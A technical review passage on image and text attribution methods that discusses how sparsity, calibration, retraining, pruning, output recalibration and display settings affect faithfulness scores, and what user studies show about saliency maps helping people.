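### Images unlike the training data

Masked and blurred photographs are out-of-distribution inputs, meaning they are unlike the images the network was trained on. A fall in the class score can therefore result from removing a region the network used, or from introducing something unfamiliar, such as a black square.

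Gomez and colleagues illustrated this in their 2022 paper by recording ResNet50's internal representations of 100 bird photographs at successive stages of masking and blurring, along with those of 500 unaltered photographs. They projected the representations onto a plane with UMAP, a technique that tries to keep similar items close together. As masking progressed, the representations left the cloud of unaltered photographs and converged on the point representing a completely black image. They were already far from the cloud when 40% of the image was masked. Blurred images also moved away but seemed to stay closer, probably because blurring preserves coarse shapes. UMAP distorts distances, so the plot is good evidence of a difference but doesn't show how much the difference affects the class score.

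Gomez and colleagues concede that DC and IC have the same weakness as the deletion and insertion areas, since they use the same altered images. For a 7 × 7 map, 40% of the image is about 20 regions, so 29 of the 49 changes that enter DC come from images with at least that much altered.

Among the one-region variants, DC-NC alters only about 2% of the image at a time, so the network receives a nearly intact photograph, while IC-NC leaves about 98% of the image blurred. DC-NC should therefore suffer least from the problem of the four correlations, though it still undervalues regions that can substitute for each other.

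In the 2023 paper that introduced these variants, Gomez and Mouchère trained a ResNet-50 on each of five datasets: birds, cars, aircraft, images of the bowel, and embryos. Damaging the images the way the tests do lowered accuracy by 11 to 33 percentage points. Some loss is inevitable when part of the bird is missing, so the drop doesn't prove that the networks behave abnormally.

More worryingly, they found that damaging the images worsened the calibration of the networks' predictions on all five datasets. The error in the networks' confidence rose from 2.3 to 9.1 on cars and from 18.2 to 28.1 on embryos. The class score is therefore a less accurate guide to the probability of the class on damaged images, yet DC and IC treat every change in the score on those images as a region's true effect.

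### Training on damaged images

Gomez and Mouchère tried to solve the problem by preparing the network for the test. They added training images with the most salient regions masked, or with everything else blurred. They also tried adversarial images and focal loss, a training objective that gives less weight to examples the network already classifies confidently and tends to improve prediction calibration.

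They then applied 12 post-hoc methods to between 100 and 200 images per dataset and calculated alpha for eight measures, including DC, IC and their one-region variants. The table gives the average change in alpha over all measures and datasets, compared with ordinary training.

| Added to training | All 12 methods | Four CAM methods | Four gradient methods | Four perturbation methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
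| Masked and blurred images | +0.061 | +0.025 | +0.003 | +0.090 |
| Focal loss | +0.032 | +0.015 | +0.020 | +0.019 |
| Damaged images and focal loss | +0.067 | +0.016 | +0.004 | +0.111 |
| Adversarial images | −0.013 | +0.048 | +0.039 | −0.008 |
| Adversarial images and focal loss | −0.008 | +0.072 | +0.046 | −0.013 |
| Damaged images with adversarial changes | +0.048 | +0.038 | +0.052 | +0.052 |
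| All three | +0.083 | +0.062 | +0.053 | +0.064 |

The gains are modest on average, but individual measures moved a lot in both directions. On the car photographs, training on damaged images with focal loss raised alpha from 0.07 to 0.36 for a measure that masks all the salient areas at once. It lowered alpha from 0.53 to 0.42 for IC-NC, and from 0.61 to 0.50 for a measure that keeps only the salient areas. All three measures were below the usual threshold of 0.65 both before and after.

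In another experiment on the cars, Gomez and Mouchère gradually increased the weight of the damaged images in training, without focal loss. Alpha rose clearly for five measures, including IC and IC-NC, but they don't list DC or DC-NC among them. Since IC-NC became more consistent here, focal loss may have made it less consistent in the first experiment. For IC, IC-NC and the insertion area, a tenth of the full weight gave most of the gain. The deletion area kept improving up to the full weight, which fits the idea that blur is a milder form of damage than black squares.

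More consistent rankings did not always allow smaller benchmarks. Gomez and Mouchère estimated the share of test images needed to keep the same winner with 95% probability. With damaged images and focal loss, the share fell from 47% to 29% for the CAM methods but rose from 70% to 76% for the perturbation methods, the group with the largest gain in alpha. The overall ranking can become more consistent across images while the top two methods remain close.

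Retraining produces a different network, which may not depend on the same regions as the original. This is a problem for anyone who needs to explain a classifier already in use. Retraining is better suited to comparing explanation methods in general, but even then a higher alpha shows only that the images agree more on a ranking, which could still be wrong.

### Whether concentration affects faithfulness scores

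If faithfulness tests favour concentrated maps, sparsity affects scores that are meant to measure faithfulness. Rescaling a map doesn't change the areas under its deletion and insertion curves, because the regions stay in the same order, but real maps that differ in concentration usually also rank regions differently.

*Making Sense of Dependence* (Novello, Fel and Vigouroux, 2022) presents HSIC, an attribution method that masks random patches of an image and measures the statistical dependence between each patch's presence and the model's output. The researchers varied the grid of patches on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with MobileNetV2 and averaged the results over 27 runs. Finer grids produce sharper maps.

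| Grid | Deletion AUC (lower is better) | Insertion AUC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 0.097 | 0.402 |
| 9 × 9 | 0.092 | 0.354 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.090 | 0.340 |

Deletion scores improved by 7% and insertion scores worsened by 15% from the coarsest of these grids to the finest. Novello and colleagues saw the same pattern when they compared HSIC with RISE, whose maps are more spread out. With ResNet50, HSIC did better on deletion (0.105 against 0.114) and RISE did better on insertion (0.554 against 0.481). They reason that a map scores well on deletion by pinpointing the important regions, while its insertion score, which they measure starting from a black image, also improves when it restores useful secondary detail.

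A finer grid can improve the order in which regions are removed, as well as the sharpness of the map. Suppose four neighbouring regions have additive effects of 0.5, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1. With a coarse map of two cells, the deletion test has to remove the first two regions together and then the last two, which gives a deletion area of 0.45. With a map that scores all four regions separately, it can remove the 0.5 region first and the 0.3 region second, which lowers the area to 0.33. The finer map is also sparser, but the area fell because the order was better.

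In this example, the finer map also has the better insertion area, 0.68 against 0.55. But insertion got worse in the HSIC experiment, so better ordering of independent effects can't be the whole explanation. The network probably needs several neighbouring regions to recognise an object, and a spread-out map restores them together. Finer grids also have more patches to score, which may make each score noisier.

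Vandersmissen and Oramas (2024), in *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, found a similar conflict among eight methods with ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The four best methods on deletion were the four worst on insertion. Integrated Gradients, which tends to highlight scattered pixels, was best on deletion (0.059), and RISE was best on insertion (0.642). The paper lists sparsity among the characteristics of a map that can significantly affect its results.

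The replacement value explains part of the advantage on deletion. Vandersmissen and Oramas also used Remove-and-Debias, which replaces a removed pixel with a noisy estimate based on its neighbours instead of a fixed value. Integrated Gradients fell from first place to seventh, while RISE rose from sixth to second. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so the estimate largely repairs a single missing pixel but can't restore a whole missing region. Fixed values therefore seem to favour scattered maps and estimated values compact ones. Comparisons between scattered and compact maps should include both tests.

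Stassin and colleagues also say that gradient methods usually score best on faithfulness measures because their maps are sparser, and they advise using some of these measures only to compare methods with similar maps. Their own correlations give this explanation limited support, as no sparsity measure correlated significantly with a faithfulness measure on both ImageNet networks. But the analysis could have detected only a very strong link, because it included only 12 kinds of map and corrected for 91 comparisons.

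## What happens when explanations are made sparser or rescaled

Someone can make attribution scores more concentrated by changing the model so that it depends on fewer features, or by changing only the scores. In the four-region example, the softmax with a coefficient of 10 changed only the scores, so they no longer matched the effects. If retraining had instead changed the effects to about 0.85, 0.12, 0.03 and 0.01, the same sparse map would have been well calibrated. A sparsity measure computed from the map alone gives the same value in both cases.

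### Adversarial training

Adversarial training changes the model by training it on inputs altered, within a fixed limit, to increase its error as much as possible. Chalasani and colleagues analysed why this concentrates Integrated Gradients scores in a one-layer network, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and applies a function such as the logistic curve to the sum.

Suppose the label is +1 or −1 and the adversary can shift every feature by up to ε. The worst shift moves each feature by the full ε and pushes the sum towards the wrong label by ε|*w*| for each weight *w*, on every example. The weight's benefit depends on the feature's strength, which is the average product of the feature and the label. If ε is 0.2, each unit of weight on a feature of strength 0.5 moves the sum towards the correct label by an average of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, while each unit on a feature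 of strength 0.1 moves it towards the wrong label by an average of 0.1.

Chalasani and colleagues prove a version of this for a single training step. If a group of features has a strength below ε, its weights shrink on average, and they shrink faster the further the strength is below ε. In ordinary training ε is zero, so weak features can keep substantial weights. The proof assumes that the group is independent of the other features once the label is known, and it doesn't describe the fully trained model.

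They then show that the Integrated Gradients scores of a one-layer network have an exact formula:

Score of feature *i* = [F(x) − F(u)] × *w*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *u*ᵢ) / Σ *w*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ − *u*ⱼ)

where F is the output, x the input and u the baseline. A weight of zero gives a score of zero, so sparse weights produce sparse attributions. The formula also has a consequence for calibration. Setting feature *i* to its baseline value changes the weighted sum by exactly *w*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *u*ᵢ), and every score is the same multiple of that change. The scores are therefore perfectly calibrated with respect to the weighted sum, whichever way the network was trained, and the gain in sparsity costs nothing in calibration. Deeper networks offer no such guarantee.

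L1 regularisation, the usual way to get sparse weights, adds the sum of the absolute weights to the training loss. Adversarial training of a one-layer network puts the same sum, multiplied by ε, inside the loss function. The two methods should therefore have similar effects on one-layer networks, and they did. On convolutional networks, however, adversarial training raised the Gini index of the Integrated Gradients scores about 4 to 15 times as much as L1 regularisation did.

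| Dataset | Network | Gini gain, adversarial | Accuracy lost | Gini gain, L1 | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | convolutional | 0.06 | 0.8% | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | convolutional | 0.06 | 4.7% | 0.008 | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | convolutional | 0.081 | 0.57% | 0.022 | 1.51% |
| Mushroom (table) | one layer | 0.06 | 2.5% | 0.06 | 2.6% |
| Spambase (table) | one layer | 0.17 | 0.9% | 0.15 | 0.1% |

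The accuracy losses in the table don't match exactly, so some comparisons are a little unfair to L1 regularisation. But when Chalasani and colleagues varied the strength of both methods, adversarial training still gave the better trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. The gains look small partly because some inputs, such as the digits, are mostly empty, and their attributions are already sparse after ordinary training.

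The main paper reports sparsity and accuracy but no test of faithfulness, so we don't know whether the sparser maps for the convolutional networks are also more faithful.

### Penalising diffuse attributions during training

Chalasani and colleagues also prove that adversarial training of a one-layer network is equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty on attributions. Shifting the input by up to ε changes the loss, and this change is attributed to the input features. The penalty is the largest sum of absolute attributions that any such shift can produce.

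A more direct approach is to penalise the attributions in the training loss. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, call such a penalty an attribution prior. Their sparsity prior rewards a high Gini index. Unlike L1 regularisation, it can't be satisfied by making all the weights smaller, because the Gini index doesn't depend on scale.

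Computing Integrated Gradients at every training step would be slow because one explanation takes 20 to 300 gradient calculations. Erion and colleagues instead used expected gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over baselines drawn from the training data. During training, they draw only one baseline and one point on the path for each example, so each step needs just one extra gradient calculation. The noise from these single draws averages out over many training steps.

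The penalty applies to each feature's mean absolute score over many examples, not to single explanations. Suppose the model explains one patient's prediction with scores (1, 0) and another's with (0, 1). Both explanations are as sparse as possible, but the mean absolute scores are (0.5, 0.5), which have a Gini index of 0. The penalty would push the model to rely on the same feature for both patients. This would help a hospital that wants to order fewer laboratory tests, but it is a different aim from making each explanation short.

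Erion and colleagues tested the sparsity prior on medical records of 13,000 patients, using 35 measurements to predict who would survive ten years. They trained on only 100 patients, used another 100 to tune the strength of the penalty, tested on the rest, and repeated this 200 times with new samples. The networks with the sparsity prior were more accurate and had sparser attributions than those with the other penalties, including L1 regularisation (p < 0.0001 for every comparison). The sparsity result is less surprising than the accuracy result, because they measured sparsity with the Gini index, which the prior directly optimises.

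The gain in accuracy does not show that sparser explanations are generally better. In another experiment, Erion and colleagues predicted how leukaemia patients' cells would respond to drugs. A prior that gives related genes similar scores also improved these predictions, although it spreads the credit over more genes. Both priors probably helped because they fitted what was already known about the problem. A third prior, which gives neighbouring pixels similar scores, made image networks more robust to noise but lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93% to 85%.

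Erion and colleagues tested the faithfulness of their attribution method, expected gradients, but not the faithfulness of explanations for the networks trained with the sparsity prior. On synthetic data, expected gradients beat Integrated Gradients on 17 of 18 tests that keep or remove the top-ranked features. The sparser networks need their own test because training can lower a feature's score without removing its influence. For example, if a model outputs *x*₁·*x*₂ − 0.5·*x*₁, its output is 0.5 when both features are 1. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives *x*₁ a score of 0 because the gradients for *x*₁ cancel along the path, yet removing *x*₁ reduces the output to 0.

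### Pruning

Pruning makes a network smaller by deleting parts of it. In *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025) asked whether pruning also makes saliency maps sparser and more faithful. They trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, deleted the smallest weights, reset the others to their initial values and trained again. They repeated this until they had deleted 70% of the weights. Accuracy stayed between 83% and 86% throughout.

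They measured sparsity with the Gini index and faithfulness separately, by removing the top-ranked pixels with Remove-and-Debias and recording the fall in accuracy. The two did not improve together:

| Method | Sparsity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | peaked at about 10% pruning | peaked at 20%, then stayed above the unpruned network |
| Integrated Gradients | peaked at about 20% pruning | hardly changed up to 20%, highest at 50% to 70% |

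For Integrated Gradients, the pruning level that gave the sparsest maps brought no clear gain in faithfulness, and the largest gains came after sparsity had stopped rising. Suwal and colleagues mention in their abstract that heavy pruning decreases sparsity, but their results describe a plateau. Either way, the Gini index would have been a poor guide to faithfulness here.

The faithfulness results are also harder to interpret because they compare different networks. A pruned network might lose accuracy faster when any pixels are removed, which would make its maps look more faithful without being better. Measuring how much accuracy each network loses when pixels are removed in random order would distinguish this effect from a real improvement in the maps. The faithfulness test gives no information about calibration because it uses only the order of the pixels.

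Pruning had less favourable effects on language models. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) removed up to 16 attention layers, the parts that let tokens exchange information, from five models with four to eight billion parameters. They explained the models' answers on eight datasets with LIME and KernelSHAP, and measured faithfulness by removing the top-ranked tokens (comprehensiveness) or keeping only those tokens (sufficiency).

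Faithfulness often fell even when accuracy stayed about the same. Removing eight layers from Llama-2 lowered its accuracy on yes-or-no questions from 0.777 to 0.765, but the comprehensiveness of its LIME explanations fell from 0.282 to 0.112. Faithfulness rose in some cases, such as judging the sentiment of tweets, where Llama-3's comprehensiveness went from 0.016 to 0.217 and its accuracy also improved. Some of these differences may reflect the models' confidence rather than the explanations, since a less confident model has less probability to lose when tokens are removed.

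Tropeano and colleagues did not measure how sparse the attributions were, so their results do not show whether sparser explanations are less faithful. They also removed whole layers without retraining, while Suwal and colleagues deleted single weights and retrained. Still, the two studies together give no reason to expect a smaller model to have better explanations.

### Combining explanations to lower entropy

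The procedures of Bhatt and colleagues leave the model unchanged. They start with several explanations of the same prediction and look for a combination with lower entropy than any of them. The first procedure moves each explanation towards the average of all of them, one feature at a time, keeping only the moves that lower entropy. It also moves the average towards each explanation in the same way, then picks the result with the lowest entropy. The second procedure finds the lowest-entropy mixture of each pair of explanations, then repeats this with the mixtures.

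They demonstrated both procedures on a single handwritten digit from MNIST. The best individual method, DeepLift, had an entropy of 3.69. The first procedure lowered this to 3.58 and the second to 3.21. The drop from 3.69 to 3.21 is equivalent to going from attribution split evenly among 40 pixels to attribution split evenly among 25.

Neither procedure runs the model again, so the scores can move away from the true effects. Suppose two explanations give the scores (1, 0.5, 0.1) and (1, 0.1, 0.5), and the true effects are (1, 0.3, 0.3). The simple average of the two explanations is then perfectly calibrated. Starting from the first explanation, the first procedure lowers the middle score to 0.3, because this reduces entropy. It leaves the last score at 0.1, because raising it would increase entropy. The result, (1, 0.3, 0.1), has an entropy of 0.76, lower than the 0.83 of either explanation,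 but it makes the second feature look three times as important as the third when their effects are equal.

The second procedure has a different problem, which is that it can hide features that matter. If two explanations agree on the sign of every score, no mixture of them has lower entropy than the sparser of the two. Any improvement must therefore come from features that one method scores as positive and another as negative, so that their scores cancel. For example, mixing (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5) in equal parts gives (1, 0), which has an entropy of 0. If the second feature really has an effect of 0.5, the first explanation was right and the mixture hides that effect.

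Bhatt and colleagues measured the faithfulness of individual methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, but not of the combined low-entropy explanations. They acknowledge that they treated one criterion at a time and leave the interaction between criteria to future work.

Sparsity can also conflict with stability. Another of their procedures replaces an example's Shapley values with a weighted average of its nearest neighbours' values, so that similar inputs get similar explanations. On hospital records with 17 features, this reduced the average change in the explanation between nearby patients from 0.47 to 0.31, but raised entropy from 2.33 to 2.61. On two smaller tables, entropy fell slightly.

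### Correcting the model's output on masked inputs

Two recent methods try to improve the scores by correcting the model's outputs when features are missing, without changing its internal weights. The first deals with missingness bias, the tendency of a model to favour certain classes when parts of the input are masked. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) give the example of a brain-scan classifier that switches from "tumor" to "healthy" when irrelevant areas are masked, although the tumour is still visible.

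Missingness bias can distort the proportions of attribution scores. Suppose masking three regions should lower the model's tumour score by 2, 1 and 0.2, but each black patch itself lowers the score by a further 1. The measured effects are then 3, 2 and 1.2, so the first region appears 2.5 times as important as the third instead of 10 times. Deletion Correlation would not reveal this error because it ignores added constants.

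Sridhar and colleagues' correction, MCal, applies a linear formula to the model's logits, the raw class scores that the softmax turns into probabilities. They fit the formula so that the corrected output for a masked input predicts the class the model chose for the intact input. They can also fit a separate formula for each proportion of masked features. On medical images, exam questions and tables, MCal often reduced missingness bias more than retraining the model did, with far less computation.

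Bias here means the difference between how often the model predicts each class on masked inputs and on intact ones. It doesn't measure calibration as this report uses the term. In the example, adding exactly 1 to the tumour score of every masked scan would restore the right proportions, but MCal's objective doesn't guarantee such a correction. If a mask covers the whole tumour, MCal's formula still learns to predict "tumor", because that was the model's answer for the intact scan. It could therefore make important regions look less important than they are.

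Sridhar and colleagues tested the resulting LIME and SHAP explanations only on the brain scans. Sufficiency improved for both methods, but this test uses only the ranking of the features. MCal may also have an advantage, because if the corrected model provides the class scores for the test, its outputs on partly masked and intact scans will be closer together even when the ranking is poor. Sridhar and colleagues did not measure the sparsity of the explanations.

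The second method corrects the model's confidence, which masking and blurring make less accurate. *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025) argues that this inaccuracy affects every explanation method that masks features and compares the outputs. The paper's correction, ReCalX, divides the logits by a temperature before the softmax. A temperature above 1 makes the model less confident. ReCalX uses a different temperature for each level of masking, fitted on masked examples with known labels.

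Calibrating a model's predictions with a temperature can change the relative sizes of attribution scores. Suppose a two-class model's logit for the predicted class, relative to the other class, is 4 for the intact image, 0 with region A masked and 2 with region B masked. The probabilities are 0.98, 0.50 and 0.88, so A appears 4.8 times as important as B when importance is measured by the drop in probability. With a temperature of 2, the probabilities become 0.88, 0.50 and 0.73, and A still ranks first but appears only 2.5 times as important.

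ReCalX improves prediction calibration. For a ResNet50 on ImageNet photographs with black masking, it cut the largest calibration error at any level of masking from 0.418 to 0.013. Ordinary temperature scaling, which fits a single temperature on intact images, reduced it only to 0.181. For a vision transformer, ordinary scaling raised the error from 0.262 to 0.306, while ReCalX reduced it to 0.008.

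The theoretical link to explanations is stronger for whole datasets than for single predictions. Decker and colleagues prove that a set of features appears less useful for reducing the model's average loss when predictions based on those features are badly calibrated. For single predictions, they give an upper limit on the mean squared difference between the actual scores and those of a perfectly calibrated model:

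2 × (largest calibration error) + √(8 ln(1/δ))

The limit holds with probability 1 − δ. At 95% probability, the second term alone is 4.9. Shapley values of a class probability lie between −1 and 1, so the mean squared difference cannot exceed 4. The limit is therefore uninformative, even for a model with no calibration error.

The experiments are better evidence. On tabular data, Decker and colleagues averaged Shapley values over 1,000 examples, removed the top-ranked features and retrained the network without them. On an electricity dataset, removing the top three features raised the loss by 33% with ReCalX and 24% without it, so the features ranked highest with ReCalX were more useful. Retraining avoids the problem of unfamiliar inputs, but it tests only the overall ranking, and on a new network. On images, ReCalX also made LIME, KernelSHAP and feature ablation more stable under tiny changes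 to the input.

Decker and colleagues show four images in which ReCalX made the scores more concentrated on the object, but these were chosen because the explanation changed substantially, and sparsity was not measured. An earlier paper, *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025), reports that the corrected explanations agree better with human perception and the positions of objects. Neither result shows that the scores are better calibrated, since a faithful map may highlight the background.

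Measuring Deletion Correlation before and after either correction would not answer the question, because both corrections change the measured effects as well as the scores. Feature ablation would get a perfect result with any model, corrected or not, if the test masked regions the same way it does. A better test would use artificial data with known, fixed contributions and check whether the correction brings the scores closer to them.

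## Whether people are helped by sparser or better scaled explanations

Gomez and colleagues suggested that people might find focused maps easier to understand. They also expected a pixel's brightness in a calibrated map to show its importance, so a reader could take twice the brightness to mean twice the importance. Measurements of maps and models can't settle either claim, because both are about people.

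Experiments can measure whether people like an explanation, understand the model better after seeing it, or do a task better with it. Sun makes a similar distinction for language models between plausibility (whether an explanation appears coherent and understandable) and utility (whether it helps users achieve a goal). People may like or trust an uninformative explanation. For example, *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) cites Lai and Tan's finding that highlighting words in a text raised people's trust in a model's predictions even when the words were random.

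### The experiment that Gomez and colleagues proposed

Gomez and colleagues outlined a way to test their measures on people:

1. Show people a network's predictions together with saliency maps, using a different explanation method for each group.
2. Ask them to predict the network's output, and rank the methods by how much they improve accuracy.
3. Compare this ranking with the ranking that each measure gives.

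The measure whose ranking came closest to the users' ranking would be the best guide to how much an explanation improves understanding. They warned that the differences might be too small to detect, because Alqaraawi and colleagues had found only a small benefit from showing users any saliency map.

In that study, 64 people with a technical background predicted whether a VGG16 network would recognise a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, they saw 12 similar ones with the network's results. Half of the participants also saw saliency maps for these 12 examples, but not for the photograph they were asked about. The maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer.

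People who saw the maps were right 60.7% of the time, and the others 55.1% (p = 0.045). The difference is about half a standard deviation, or less than one extra correct answer in 14. The maps had a much larger effect on what people noticed. Parts that a map could highlight, such as ears or legs, made up 84% of the features that participants named with maps and 55% without. Noticing the right features was evidently not enough for people to know what the network would do with a new photograph. The maps did not change people's confidence either.

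If switching from one explanation method to another had half the effect of adding maps, an experiment would need about 240 people per method for an 80% chance of detecting it. With only six methods, a measure's ranking would have to match the users' ranking on at least 14 of the 15 pairs for the agreement to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

### A close version of the experiment

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) had already reported an experiment much like this one, with six attribution methods and 1,150 recruits. In each of three rounds, participants saw five images with the model's predictions and explanations, then predicted its output on seven new images without explanations. Hiding the explanations during the test matters because participants could otherwise get the answer from a map without having learned anything about the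 model.

Each person saw only one kind of explanation, with about 30 people per group. One group saw no explanation, and a control group saw maps of visually striking areas that had nothing to do with the model. There were three tasks:

- predicting a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the background
- predicting a classifier that sorted leaves from two plant families
- predicting a ResNet50 that often confused kit foxes with red foxes

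The table gives each group's accuracy divided by that of the group without explanations. An asterisk marks a statistically significant improvement.

| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
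| Plain gradients | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Saliency maps can help people. In the last round on huskies and wolves, people who had learned from Grad-CAM were right 84% of the time, against 63% for those without explanations. But the best method depended on the task. Plain gradients tied for last on huskies and wolves and for first on leaves, and across all six methods the two rankings were, if anything, slightly negatively correlated. A measure that ranked the methods the same way on both tasks could therefore not match the users' results on both.

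Colin and colleagues then compared these results with two automatic scores. One of them, the deletion score, did not predict which methods helped people, and the least useful methods were among the best on it. The deletion test uses only the order of the attribution scores, so this result has no bearing on calibration.

The other score was complexity, which they estimated from how well each map compresses as a JPEG. On huskies and wolves, the methods with simpler maps were more useful. There was no clear pattern on leaves, and no method helped on foxes. In the introduction, they say that complexity predicts failures better than faithfulness does, but in the discussion they call the correlation weak and too low to explain why the methods fail.

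Even the husky and wolf result doesn't support sparsity. JPEG compresses smooth areas well, so a broad, smooth blob counts as simple even though its attribution is spread out, while a few hundred bright pixels scattered over an image are sparse but compress badly. Grad-CAM, the most useful method on this task, produces smooth maps because it enlarges a coarse grid. It probably succeeded because people only had to notice that the classifier used the background, and a coarse blob is enough for that. The leaves differed in fine details such as veins and edges, which the gradient methods can show.

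For the foxes, Colin and colleagues suggest that the problem is missing information. A saliency map can show that the network used the ears, but not whether it used their shape, size or colour. They found that maps were less useful when the highlighted parts of the two classes looked alike. If they are right, making the map sparser or better calibrated would not help, since neither change adds the missing information.

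### Shorter explanations and fewer features

*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) varied the amount of information in explanations directly, using sets of rules instead of saliency maps. The rules described the food preferences or medical treatment of aliens, so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge. Each set had 2, 5 or 10 lines, and each rule's conclusion had 2 or 5 terms. Participants used the rules to work out a recommendation, check one, or decide whether a change to the input would affect it.

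In this study, participants took longer to use longer explanations, by about one second for each extra line and two for each extra term. They also rated 10-line explanations about 0.4 points harder to use than 2-line ones on a five-point scale. Length had no significant effect on their accuracy.

Two features of the study may have hidden an effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed, and they analysed only 367 of 900 recruits, mainly because the others had failed the practice questions. (The paper also describes the effect of length on time as significant only for the recipes, while its table gives much stronger evidence for the medical version.)

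Each new concept in the rules slowed people down by about six seconds, and giving a concept its own name and line, instead of leaving it inside a longer rule, slowed them down by a further 8 to 13 seconds. Length was not the main source of difficulty, which is a problem for using sparsity to measure readability. Subhash and colleagues define complexity as the mental effort an explanation requires, but they acknowledge that the formulas measure size in various ways.

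Lage and colleagues review some older studies that give reasons for longer explanations. Kulesza and colleagues found that people needed complete explanations to form an accurate picture of how a recommendation system worked. Bussone and colleagues found that detailed explanations in a clinical decision support system increased trust but also led people to rely on the system too much, while short or absent explanations had the opposite effects.

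*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) comes closer to testing sparsity and scale together. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The model used either two or eight features, and participants either saw its coefficients or did not. The two-feature and eight-feature versions predicted the same rounded price for almost every apartment.

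Coefficients show exactly how much the prediction changes with each feature. If a bathroom adds $350,000 to the predicted price, a reader knows that removing one would lower it by $350,000. People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model therefore had an explanation that was both short and perfectly scaled. In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, they predicted the model's output much better than the other groups did, by roughly 0.9 standard deviations as calculated from the reported test statistic.

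With eight features, however, seeing exact coefficients seems to have made people worse at predicting the model's output. Those who saw all eight did worst of the four groups, behind even those who saw no coefficients. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did not plan this comparison, but they found the same result in their second experiment. They suggest that participants had too much information to process. If so, accurate proportions may help readers only when an explanation has few features. But reading eight coefficients requires arithmetic and looking at a heatmap does not, so the result may not apply to heatmaps.

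Better understanding did not lead to better decisions. On ordinary apartments, people with the clear two-feature model followed its predictions no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box followed theirs, although following the model would have made their estimates more accurate. In the first experiment, people with the clear model did report more confidence in it than the black-box group reported in theirs.

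Seeing the coefficients also made one serious error harder to correct. The model overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms because it gave a high value to every bathroom. People who saw the coefficients stayed closer to the inflated price than those who did not, by about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.3 in the second. The difference nearly disappeared when people saw a notice that the apartment was unusual, so the coefficients had probably distracted them from its odd layout.

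### How the display changes the scores

The software that draws a saliency map can change how sparse the map looks and how large its scores appear relative to one another. In *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions*, Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues (2019) propose that a feature with twice the attribution of another should look twice as bright, a property they call graphical integrity. They write that the most obvious way to achieve this is to scale the scores linearly, so that the largest gets the maximum brightness of 255, and to use separate colours for positive and negative scores. However, they call the result naive because it can leave most of the attribution invisible.

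Suppose a calibrated map has three regions with scores of 25, 5 and 1. Common display rules give them these brightness values:

| Display rule | Region A | Region B | Region C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by the highest score | 255 | 51 | 10 |
| Min-max normalisation | 255 | 43 | 0 |
| Cut scores above 5 down to 5, then divide by the highest | 255 | 255 | 51 |

Only dividing by the highest score keeps all the proportions. Cutting off the highest scores (clipping) makes A and B look equally important.

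Even with linear scaling, readers may not perceive the right proportions. Sundararajan and colleagues note that people don't perceive brightness linearly. Doubling a pixel's value on a standard monitor also roughly quadruples the light it emits. Many heatmaps use a scale from blue through green to red, so a doubled score appears as a different hue instead of twice the brightness. If the map lies over a photograph, the photograph's light and dark areas also affect how the scores look.

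Linear scaling can also make a diffuse map look sparse, so Sundararajan and colleagues propose clipping the highest scores. They used Integrated Gradients to explain why a network labelled a photograph "fireboat". The display seemed to show only about the top 500 pixels, which held 7.7% of the total attribution. Across 63 images of about a million pixels each, they found that around 150,000 pixels would have to be visible to show 80% of the attribution. Clipping the top 1% of scores in the fireboat map made many more pixels visible, but it hid the differences among the strongest ones.

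Clipping the lowest scores instead makes a map sparser. The appendix to *Negative Flux Aggregation to Estimate Feature Attributions* (2023) uses a display rule that raises every score below the 80th percentile to that percentile, lowers every score above the 99th to the 99th, and rescales the result to run from 0 to 1. At least 80% of the image then has a score of zero, whatever the original map looked like. Applied to uniformly random scores, this rule would raise maximum over mean from 2 to about 9.5, and the Gini index from 0.33 to 0.87. By maximum over mean, that is sparser than any of the ResNet50 maps in the bird benchmark. The rule is meant only for display, but the differences a reader sees between two published heatmaps may come from their display settings.

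Sundararajan and colleagues tested the effect of clipping on five ophthalmologists, who assessed photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. For each of 87 photographs, two of the doctors compared two displays of the same Integrated Gradients scores. One was linear, and the other clipped the scores at the 30th and 95th percentiles. The doctors preferred the linear display about two to one. (Both doctors preferred the clipped version of the photograph that the paper uses as its example, which is therefore not typical.)

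The linear maps looked more concentrated and also kept the proportions, so either property could explain the preference. The doctors' complaints suggest it was concentration, since they said that the clipped maps highlighted irrelevant features and that the linear maps missed important ones.

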